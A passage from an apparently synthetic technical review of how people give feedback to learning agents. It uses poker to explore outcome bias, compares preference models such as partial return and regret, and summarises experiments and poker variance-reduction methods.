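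$$\text{UCB}(s,a) = \bar{f}(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t_s}{t_{s,a}}}.$$

Here $\bar{f}(s,a)$ is the average score for action $a$ in situation $s$, $t_s$ is the number of times the situation has come up, and $t_{s,a}$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in it. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so it later retries actions that scored badly at first. (He and colleagues swap the two counts in print, presumably by mistake, since that would favour the actions tried most often.) On the river, UCB would still try calling occasionally, but a trainer who judged by results would teach it to fold most of the time.

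Most trainers using ABLUF were satisfied before the 15-step limit, while the other algorithms needed more steps. ABLUF's dog also caught more rats per step and ended up closer to the best policy. All three differences were statistically significant.

The game's formulas show how much luck the trainers faced. The table gives the dog's chances when the best point is the third of the six. Its last column gives the average approval from an imaginary trainer who presses "good" after every catch and "bad" after every miss.

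| Distance from the best point | Chance of a catch | Average approval, judging only by catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | +0.42 |
| 1 | 55% | +0.11 |
| 2 | 26% | −0.48 |
| 3 | 7% | −0.85 |

A worse action can pay more in the dog game. If one dog goes to the best point and another, on a separate occasion, goes one point away, there is a 16% chance that only the second dog catches its rat and a 32% chance that only the first does. Every catch is worth the same, so the point with the highest expected value also succeeds most often, and even the imaginary trainer would approve of it most. By contrast, the river call in poker is the better action but loses 70% of the time. The dog game therefore tests whether an algorithm can cope with noise, but not whether it can cope with the bias that would make a poker agent fold a profitable call.

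He and colleagues do not report how trainers responded when the dog missed from the best point, so the trial does not measure outcome bias directly. The dog misses from there 29% of the time, but ABLUF is designed on the assumption that a trainer disapproves of the preferred action only about 1% of the time. Trainers who punished every miss would therefore have kept steering ABLUF away from the best point. ABLUF's success suggests that many trainers excused misses as bad luck, perhaps because they could see that the rat had gone somewhere unusual.

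### Finding the right brightness for a lamp

In the second trial, 40 students taught a lamp how bright it should be for reading, watching videos and talking to other people. The lamp had ten levels, from off to almost full brightness. The students responded to each level by pressing a button for approval, disapproval or no feedback, so giving no feedback was also a deliberate choice. He and colleagues also tested a method called QUERY, in which students chose the level themselves.

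There was no limit on time or steps. When a level seemed right, the student stayed in that light for a minute and then checked that the algorithm kept to it for two more steps. He and colleagues counted the steps and measured discomfort as the sum of the squared distances between each level tried and the student's favourite. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each situation.

| Method | Total squared distance | Steps |
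|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 13.33 ± 4.59 | 5.96 ± 1.50 |
| QUERY (direct choice) | 17.75 ± 4.68 | 7.85 ± 2.32 |
| I-SABL | 23.22 ± 11.82 | 8.21 ± 3.37 |
| UCB | 40.48 ± 11.09 | 14.72 ± 3.49 |

ABLUF needed 24% fewer steps than the students did when they chose light levels themselves. He and colleagues explain that people find it hard to identify their favourite level without comparing it with others, and that they tend to overcorrect. A student who found the lamp too bright often picked a very dark level next. Dividing the average total distance from the favourite level by the average number of steps gives about 2.2 for ABLUF and 2.3 for direct choice, so ABLUF's total was lower almost entirely because it finished sooner.

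The uncertainty here comes only from perception, and none of the levels occasionally produces an unusually large reward. The students also could not be wrong about which level was best, whereas a hold'em trainer can be happy with an agent that folds when calling would be profitable.

Both trials also order the actions along a line, which suits ABLUF. When a student approves of one brightness level, ABLUF treats the neighbouring levels as more promising too, whereas UCB and I-SABL learn about each level separately. Some of ABLUF's advantage may therefore come from using the order of the actions, and the trials did not separate this effect from that of its handling of uncertain feedback.

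### Simulated trainers

He and colleagues then used simulated trainers to vary the difficulty of both tasks. These trainers followed ABLUF's own model of feedback, with $\sigma$, which controls how quickly approval fades with distance, set to 1. To test whether learning $\sigma$ helped, He and colleagues also ran BLUF, a simpler version of the algorithm with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.1, 1 or 3. ABLUF did better than every competitor except the version of BLUF with $\sigma$ fixed at the correct value of 1.

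All the algorithms did worse when there were more actions to choose from. In the dog game, the lowest possible chance of a catch falls from about 14% ($e^{-2}$) with three actions to practically zero ($e^{-32}$) with nine. The number of situations had much less effect on how many rats the dog caught.

ABLUF usually learned $\sigma$ accurately, except in the hardest and easiest settings. With four situations and nine actions, 15 steps per situation were too few to find the preferred actions, so the algorithm compared approval rates against the wrong action and moved $\sigma$ in the wrong direction. With two situations and three actions, it found the best actions so quickly that it collected too little feedback to estimate $\sigma$, but this did no harm. The first failure is more worrying for hold'em, where players can choose from many bet sizes and the same situation rarely comes up 15 times.

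The final test, which He and colleagues call the "worst case", was the one with randomly generated trainers. It required only that a trainer give the optimal action the most approval and the least disapproval. The imaginary dog trainer who judges only by catches would meet this condition, but the two-button trainer on the river would not.

### Inconsistent feedback without luck

People also give inconsistent feedback when chance plays no part. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured this in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button, without being told that the second hundred repeated the first. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

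The workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. Those who gave scores matched their earlier score exactly only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time. Some of the changes were systematic. By Yu and colleagues' measure, 48 of the 90 workers became more generous in the second half and 26 became harsher.

If the workers had made random mistakes at a constant rate, agreement of 76.3% would mean that about 14% of their answers were wrong. A hold'em trainer who knew the river call was right but made mistakes at this rate would still give it an average approval of 0.86 − 0.14 = +0.72. A trainer who made no random mistakes but judged the call by its results would give it an average of −0.4.

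Trainers made fewer mistakes in the experiments by Loftin and colleagues, where a virtual dog only had to run towards the edge a rat was coming from. Some trainers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded at the wrong moment.

Volunteers and paid online workers also used silence differently when training the same kind of virtual dog. In 125 of the 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually ignored mistakes. Only 14% of the paid workers' sessions followed this pattern, and most of these trainers responded to both correct actions and mistakes. Many of the volunteers were recruited for their experience of training real dogs, which probably explains much of the difference. A designer who learned what silence means from one group could easily misinterpret it in the other.

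In *Mountain Car*, a standard test, an agent must drive a car up a hill. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people who judged the agent's last action were less accurate than people who recommended an action, probably because their responses arrived after the agent had moved on. In hold'em, a trainer who reacts late may already have seen the next card, so luck could affect the feedback even when the delay is otherwise harmless.

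### When standards shift

A trainer's standards can also depend on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. For two rounds it was "bad" (it cut across the forbidden squares), "alright" (it avoided them but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

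| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the step if the dog had behaved badly earlier and criticised it if the dog had behaved well, which is consistent with the idea behind COACH. They also criticised the step when the dog's earlier behaviour had been "alright". This does not fit that idea, because the step was no better or worse than usual and so had zero advantage. Participants may have expected the dog to learn something after two rounds of feedback.

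Luck in earlier hands could affect this kind of judgement even if the trainer rates each new action before seeing its result. A hold'em trainer who has just watched the agent lose several well-played hands may think it is playing badly and then praise a mediocre call as an improvement. After a lucky run, the same trainer may expect more and criticise the same call. None of these experiments tested for this effect.

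Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found signs that people's standards shift during longer sessions. They reanalysed feedback from 50 people who had continuously rated agents learning three video games, *Bowling* for five minutes and *Find Treasure* and *Hide and Seek* for ten minutes each. When Ji and Chen grouped similar moments of play, nearly identical behaviour could get very different ratings at different times, though the pattern was weaker in *Bowling*. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to pursue the goal.

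Their remedy is to compare only ratings given close together. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairwise comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it treats them as equal. It then trains a model of each person's preferences, which continues to guide the agent after the person has left.

When Ji and Chen used feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the older method in *Find Treasure*. Ji and Chen got the best results by having the 50 models vote on which of two stretches of play was better. In two of the games, agents trained on these votes outperformed agents trained on a detailed reward that experts designed.

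Short windows protect the agent from slow changes in a trainer's standards, but not from feedback based on results, because a card can turn a good call into a losing one within five seconds. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but if all 50 people judged river calls by their results, their models would tend to agree on folding, and the vote would make the agent more confident in the wrong action.

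### Working out when to trust a trainer

A program can estimate how reliable each trainer is instead of averaging them together. Yamagata and colleagues tested their method, which checks a trainer's labels against the score, with eight simulated trainers in a small version of *Pac-Man*. The trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and the program's estimates converged to the correct values. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program learned to do the opposite of the first one's advice. When the program instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, it performed much worse.

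Unlike the two-button trainer, these trainers were equally reliable in every situation. The program's initial assumption about a trainer's accuracy also matters. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used four simulated trainers, and its program started as if it had already seen 90 correct and 10 incorrect labels from each. If a trainer was right only 30% of the time, as on the river, the program would need to check more than 200 further labels before its estimate of that trainer's accuracy fell below 50%.

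*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) estimated the reliability of people's advice separately for each situation. Its 28 participants advised a robot on what to do next, rather than approving of what it had done. The robot had to sort objects by weight, but in the first experiments the colours of the objects and boxes suggested sorting by colour. Participants gave good advice about picking up objects but often bad advice about where to put them.

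The program's trust in a piece of advice is the lowest of three scores. The first measures how consistently the person has recommended the same action in that situation. The second compares the rewards that followed different pieces of advice. The third uses signs of uncertainty, such as slow responses and facial movements. Scherf and colleagues replayed the participants' advice to the learning program and found that the first two scores helped it learn significantly faster than a method that gradually lowered trust in all advice.

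Signs of uncertainty were less dependable. When participants had to sort unfamiliar objects by weight, they took a median of 2.56 seconds to respond, compared with 1.27 seconds for advice unrelated to sorting. But in the first experiment, where they received no feedback on the results, they gave sorting advice slightly faster than other advice, even though much of it was wrong. People can be quick and confident because they have misunderstood the task, and a poker trainer who has just seen a bad call win may respond just as quickly.

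The hindsight score would be risky in hold'em. For each situation and recommended action, the program remembers only the *highest* total reward it has ever seen, $R_{\max}$, and places it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$o(s,a) = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}.$$

This makes sense in the sorting task, where correct placements always earn 10 points and incorrect ones always lose 10. In poker, the program would keep the luckiest result. If the agent followed advice to call with the nine and eight in ten hands, it would have a 61% chance of hitting at least one seven. After one seven, the recorded gain for that advice would be 2,000 chips, and no number of later losses would lower it. Using the average reward would fix this, but the program would need enough hands to average out the luck.

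Scherf and colleagues based the hindsight score on earlier work by Kessler Faulkner and others, whose program keeps, reverses or discards a trainer's approval of each action in each situation. Reversing the approval would be the right response to the two-button trainer on the river, provided the program had the value of the call.

### No human trainers at the poker table

No published trial appears to have had people train a hold'em agent by approving or disapproving of its actions. Recent studies of human feedback have mostly used tasks whose rewards involve little or no luck. Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid, where a blue ball always earned 4 points and stepping in lava always lost 3. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of behaviour in Reacher, a simulated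 control task. They used the rating scale unevenly, and some gave a particular rating to only one recording.

Some poker programs are described as learning from human feedback even though they had no human trainers. *PokerGPT* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model to play hold'em with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The data came from online players' recorded games, and the reward labels were those players' win rates. Nobody judged the individual actions. A player's win rate averages out some of the luck in single hands, but with win rates as labels, a winning player's mistakes get the same credit as that player's best decisions.

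Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization*, also use a "teacher" that is not a person. In two tiny forms of poker, the teacher is a computed near-equilibrium strategy that gives the expected value of each action. Training penalises the language model for choosing actions worth less than the teacher's average, so luck with the cards does not make a bad action look good. For six-player hold'em, they had no reliable values and instead used actions derived from Pluribus, a program that has beaten professional players. The model's most likely action matched those actions 77.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model trained by plain imitation. With only three training runs per method, that difference is too small to show that either method is better.

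*Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (2013) reports a more direct comparison from an earlier hold'em experiment, in which a learning agent rewarded for good decisions did better in most tests than one rewarded for good outcomes. This fits the argument for judging the call before the river card appears, but it does not show whether a human trainer could supply such rewards.

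## Asking people to compare two stretches of play

A trainer who cannot say how good a call was may still be able to tell which of two short clips of play is better. Many programs learn from such comparisons. But a trainer can judge the clips by the chips won or lost or by the agent's decisions, and in a game of chance the agent often does better in chips in the clip where it made worse decisions.

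### From choices to a reward function

The program looks for a reward function, a rule that gives every step of play a number, that would explain the choices people made. To do this it needs a *preference model*, which predicts how likely a person is to choose one clip over another. The usual model is the exponential formula for comparisons given earlier, with a score $f(\sigma)$ for each clip $\sigma$. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the formula can be written as a logistic function:

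$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\sigma_1)-f(\sigma_2))}}.$$

If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being the person's choice. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The program then searches for the reward function with the lowest total loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \ln P(\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{other clip}).$$

A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward function gave the person's choice a 90% chance, and 2.3 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. After fitting the reward function, the program trains an agent to maximize that reward.

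The formula does not specify how to score a clip. Christiano and colleagues used the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Most later work has done the same, including *SENIOR*, a 2025 method for choosing which clips to show people.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that partial return poorly describes what people compare. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although nearly everyone would choose the first. Partial return also depends on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than keeping the money, even if tickets lose money on average.

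### Three ways to score a clip

Two alternatives look beyond the rewards in the clip. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from situation $s$ if the agent plays as well as possible, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total if it first takes action $a$ and then plays as well as possible. For a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_n$ and collects rewards $r_t$ along the way,

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t,$$

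$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0),$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for regret. The table shows all three for the river call, which is worth 10 chips on average, and for the call with the nine and eight, which loses 730.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
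|---|---|---|---|
| River call that wins | +150 | +140 | 0 |
| River call that loses | −50 | −60 | 0 |
| Fold on the river | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Nine-eight call, seven comes | +2,000 | +2,000 | 730 |
| Nine-eight call, no seven | −1,000 | −1,000 | 730 |
| Fold the nine and eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compared regret would choose the river call over the fold, and the fold over the call with the nine and eight, regardless of how the cards fell. Under either of the other scores, the choice would depend on the result.

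Change in expected return does better if the clip stops early. Suppose the clip ends after the agent calls with the nine and eight but before the last card. The agent has paid 1,000 chips for a 9% chance of collecting 3,000, which is worth 270. The change in expected return is −730, the same size as the regret. Partial return is −1,000, as it would be for a good call of the same size.

### Subtracting the effect of chance

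Knox and colleagues begin with games that involve no chance. In such a game, the agent's prospects can get worse only through a poor choice, so they measure an action by how much it lowers the expected total:

$$\text{regret}_d = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Summed over a clip, the values in the middle cancel and leave the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

This measure goes wrong once chance is involved. On the river, it gives a losing call 10 − (−50) = 60, a winning call 10 − 150 = −140, and a fold 10 − 0 = 10. A losing call looks worse than a fold, although calling was right. To correct this, Knox and colleagues work out how far chance moved the result from what the action was worth on average:

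$$\text{luck} = \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The losing call had luck of −50 − 10 = −60, and the winning call had luck of 150 − 10 = +140. Adding luck to the first measure gives 60 − 60 = 0 for the loss and −140 + 140 = 0 for the win. In general, the bracket that describes what actually happened appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t).$$

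An optimal action therefore has zero regret whatever the outcome. The call with the nine and eight has a regret of −2,000 + 2,730 = 730 even when the seven comes. Poker researchers make a similar subtraction when they measure how well a program plays.

In hold'em, the two values must be averages over the cards the agent could not see. A trainer who sees the opponent's winning hand and treats it as known will conclude that folding was the best play, and will give the losing river call a regret of 50 instead of zero. So a designer who wants trainers to compare regret should hide the opponent's cards from them.

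### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues ask whether a program could learn the right behaviour from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips. They call a preference model *identifiable* if any reward function that fits all these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, because the clips with zero regret always rank highest and together contain every optimal action in every situation.

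Partial return can fail the test in three ways, one of which involves chance. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. A person who always chooses the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 11, which makes the risk worth taking, or 9, which doesn't. A person who compared regret would rank both the win and the loss above the safe action if the prize were 11, and below it if the prize were 9.

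As in the ranking model of Liu and colleagues, the trainer's occasional mistakes would reveal the size of the gaps, and the program could then calculate the expected value of the risk. This would add little in hold'em, though, because the program would only recover the chip count, which it already has.

The other two failures can occur even when nothing in the game is random. Adding the same number to every reward does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher partial return, but it can change what the agent should do. If each step towards a goal earns +1 instead of -1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. And if each clip contains only one action, the agent cannot learn from partial returns how much the person discounts later rewards.

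Knox and colleagues also ran simulations with random payoffs. On small grids, an agent could walk to a safe square worth 50 points or to a risky square with two equally likely payoffs. Simulated trainers compared 3,000 pairs of clips, and the program learned using the same preference model the trainers followed. The table shows how many of ten grids the agent ended up playing nearly optimally.

| Payoffs of the risky square | Average | Trainers compare regret | Trainers compare partial return, no mistakes | Trainers compare partial return, some mistakes |
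|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Comparisons based on regret worked in every case, with or without mistakes. But the simulated trainers knew the exact regret of every clip, so the results show how useful such comparisons would be if people could make them.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues say will be less true of people with less expertise. It further assumes that people choose the better decision even when the worse one had the better result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

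### What people chose in a game without chance

To find out what people actually compare, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game. A van drives around a grid, losing one point on most moves. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Participants learned the rules, drove the van themselves and then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Of the 143 participants, 58 did poorly on questions about the game and another 35 at some point preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

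The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made, so neither model predicted individual choices very well. With few comparisons, the program found a nearly optimal policy more often when it used the regret model. With many, both models worked, although partial return needed extra pairs of clips chosen to make up for its insensitivity to constants added to the reward.

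Because nothing in this game happens by chance, regret and change in expected return are the same apart from their sign, so the data cannot show which of the two people used. They do show that people consider where a clip leads as well as the points collected in it. The data don't test whether people would forgive a good decision that turned out badly, and the experiments on outcome bias give reason to doubt that they would.

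A more flexible model, with the weight of each part of the score fitted to the data, reduced the loss to 0.55. People gave the value of the starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. If two clips began with different hands, a hold'em trainer with the same habit would tend to blame an agent for being dealt bad cards.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids using partial return to simulate people's choices between short clips, because Knox and colleagues found that it does not match human judgements.

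A program that assumes people compare partial return can also learn from people who compare regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the program will then learn each action's advantage over the best one and treat it as a reward. On the river, it would learn 0 for calling and −10 for folding, and the agent would correctly call. Errors in these estimates can be harmful if they let the agent collect reward by repeatedly returning to the same state, but a hand of hold'em never returns to an earlier state.

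In the 2022 simulations without chance, programs that assumed trainers were comparing regret when they were actually comparing partial return did worse than programs that made the reverse mistake. A designer who is unsure what trainers are comparing therefore has some reason to keep the simpler assumption of partial return.

### Changing what people compare

Another option is to change the trainers' behaviour to suit the program. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery game. They showed people the relevant quantity next to each clip, trained them to work it out themselves, or changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment also had a control group.

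The table shows how often people chose the clip that scored better under the model the researchers wanted them to follow. "Significant" means the intervention group's choices fitted that model significantly better than the control group's.

| Intervention | People (intervention / control) | Intended model | Control | Intervention | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
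| | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question, no chance | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| New question, random tunnels | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
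| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

In all four experiments without chance, the control group's choices fitted regret better than partial return. People tended to look ahead without being encouraged to, so the regret interventions had less room to improve the fit.

Showing the quantities had a large effect, even though nobody told participants to use them. One group saw each clip's score, and another saw its "opportunity cost", the researchers' everyday name for regret. But calculating these numbers requires the true reward function, and if the regret of every action were already known, there would be no need to ask people about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present this experiment as a proof of concept.

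The training taught people to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", and they practised on clips with feedback. In the main test, the researchers also asked which path was higher on the quantity they had taught. The results therefore show that people could follow an instruction, but they don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question. Participants found the regret rule more natural, with an average agreement of 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

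The samples were small. In the training and wording experiments, each group had nine or ten people who compared about 50 pairs each, and the significance tests treated every answer as a separate observation. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from several hundred independent answers. Many people also failed the comprehension checks. In the first wording experiment, the researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 participants.

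### When trained people moved to a new game

A trainer might learn the idea of regret in a simple game and then apply it in poker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training people in the delivery game and then having them compare clips from a space game with different rewards. In the space game, a spaceship had to reach Earth and lost five points for each ordinary move and 100 for hitting a sheep.

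Training in partial return carried over to the second game, but training in regret made no detectable difference there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a harder calculation and then a second game. On scales from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, versus 1.2 for the partial-return group, and their own skill at the calculation at 4.6, versus 6.0. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The regret group again agreed more with the rule they had learned.

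Reward functions learned from the regret group's answers led to nearly optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's, although those answers fitted regret no better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest encouraging people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, since untrained people already tend to do this, but they did not test the idea.

### The random tunnels

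Changing the question is the easiest intervention. The neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", resembles the one researchers still use. For example, *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing informative comparisons, asks "Which trajectory do you prefer?" In the delivery game without chance, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's choices towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them towards regret.

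Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added chance to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random, with no penalty. A tunnel is a good bet far from the destination, because it may save many moves, but a bad bet close to it.

In their illustration of the problem, a van that leaves a tunnel by the exit with a sheep on top loses 50 points and the game ends. Suppose a van near its destination can expect 46 points by driving on, but it enters a tunnel instead. The tunnel has three equally likely exits, worth 49, 40 and −50 points, so it is worth 13 on average and entering it has a regret of 33. If the van comes out at the best exit, its expected return has still risen by 3. A person who compared changes in expected return would choose this lucky clip over one in which the van sensibly drove on, while a person who compared regret would choose the sensible drive.

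This is the same conflict as in the hand with the nine and eight. Of these experiments, only this one could show whether the wording of the question helps people discount luck. One group of ten answered the question about better decision-making. A second group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers meant to draw attention to both the points in the clip and where the van ended up. A control group answered the neutral question.

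Neither new question significantly moved people towards the intended model. Among those asked about decision-making, 61.2% of choices matched regret, compared with 65.9% in the control group, while the logistic model fitted their choices slightly better. Neither difference was significant. The reward functions learned from their answers were better than the control group's when the program had many answers, but no better or worse when it had few.

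Asking people which path they would prefer to start with moved their choices significantly towards regret, which was not the question's purpose. The main text gives the significance level as $p < 0.05$, but an appendix gives $p < 0.01$. With ten people per group and several comparisons, this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether people forgive bad luck. Regret and change in expected return give the same answer when neither van enters a tunnel, and the published percentages combine those pairs with the ones in which luck mattered. A better test would use only pairs in which a good decision turned out badly or a bad one turned out well.

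### Judging regret in a game one plays badly

Even a trainer who tries to compare decisions has to know which one was better. This was fairly easy in the delivery game. Its designers wanted bad moves to be obvious and the best move to be hard to find, but a participant could look at the map and count squares. In hold'em, the trainer has to estimate how often the opponent is bluffing.

A small misjudgement can reverse the answer. The river call wins 30% of the time and needs to win 25% of the time to break even. A trainer who believes it wins only 20% of the time will value it at −10 chips and choose the fold however the hand ended, which misleads the program even without outcome bias.

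Trainers will probably be most useful for catching large mistakes. Suppose a trainer's choices follow the logistic formula, with 100 chips counting as one unit. Given the nine and eight, the trainer will choose the fold over the call 99.9% of the time. On the river, where the regret of folding is only 10 chips, the trainer will choose the call 52.5% of the time, and the program would need about 1,600 comparisons to be reasonably sure this wasn't chance. An expert for whom 10 chips counted as one unit would choose the call 73% of the time, and the program would need only about 15 comparisons.

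Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to regret because people may not know the best way to play. They propose that people instead judge how well the agent they are watching would do if it carried on playing as it does now. Leaving out discounting, the score of a clip with $L$ actions is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L-1} r_t + Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $\xi$ is the person's error. In a clip with a single decision, nothing remains but an estimate of what the action is worth on average, so the result of the hand has no effect. The trainer will value the river call above the fold as long as both estimates are within 5 chips of the truth. In longer clips, luck on the earlier actions counts again.

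Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm with simulated judges on robot-control tasks and making a language model's output less toxic. In the robot tasks, they replaced the person's estimate with the reward the agent later collected. In a game like hold'em, that substitute would let luck affect the comparisons again, and the experiments do not show that people can make the estimate the method needs.

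A designer could also show trainers the full range of possible results, so they don't have to make the estimate themselves. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulate each action of a robot among pedestrians 50 times and have judges compare the full spread of results. For the river call, a trainer would see three wins of 150 chips and seven losses of 50, next to a certain 0 for folding.

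Knowing the odds does not guarantee that people will choose the higher average, however. One of the simulated judges used by Tung and colleagues followed a standard psychological model in which a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain and rare events loom larger than they should. A program that assumed judges cared only about averages learned a distorted reward function from this judge. A program that also estimated the judge's attitude to risk did better, but it did worse than the simpler program when the judge really did care only about averages. With the heavier weight on losses alone, the river call would be worth

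$$0.3 \times 150 - 0.7 \times 2.25 \times 50 \approx -34,$$

and a trainer who felt this way would choose the fold despite knowing exactly how often the call wins.

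## Taking luck out of poker results

People who compare clips of play have to discount the luck in each one. Poker researchers face the same problem when they test which of two players is better, but they can calculate how much each card helped or hurt a player and subtract that from the result. The adjusted result is close to what a trainer's feedback should convey, so the method also shows what a trainer would need to know.

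### How much of a result is luck

In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a leading poker program. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

In the computer matches that Burch and colleagues ran, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If Claudico's results varied as much, the standard error after 80,000 hands was roughly 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claudico lost by only about twice that.

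Smaller differences in skill take even longer to detect. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost and colleagues. If results were scattered by the same amount, a player with that edge would need about 270,000 hands for their average winnings to be two standard errors above zero. *Playing the Player* (2025) found, in a trial of more than 64,000 hands, that results over 10,000-hand stretches could swing by as much as 18 big blinds per 100 hands.

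### One pot with the luck removed

Suppose that two players each put in their last 100 chips and turn over their cards before the dealer has finished. One of them has an 80% chance of winning. This player will end up 100 chips ahead or 100 behind, and the average is

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = +60 \text{ chips.}$$

A win is therefore 40 chips better than average, and a loss is 160 chips worse. Subtracting this luck gives 100 − 40 = 60 after a win and −100 + 160 = 60 after a loss, so the remaining cards no longer affect the player's score. The luck averages 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160 = 0, so removing it favours neither player in the long run. Knox and colleagues subtract luck in the same way when they define regret.

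Many players use software that makes this correction whenever someone is all-in. But *Playing the Player* estimates that the correction accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a hand. Most hands end without an all-in bet, and when there is one, the favourite may already have been lucky to get the better cards.

### Correcting for every card

Statisticians call the general technique a *control variate*. It uses a second quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose average they already know. In poker, this could be the strength of a player's starting hand. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write the corrected result as

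$$\hat{v} = v - c\,(w - \omega),$$

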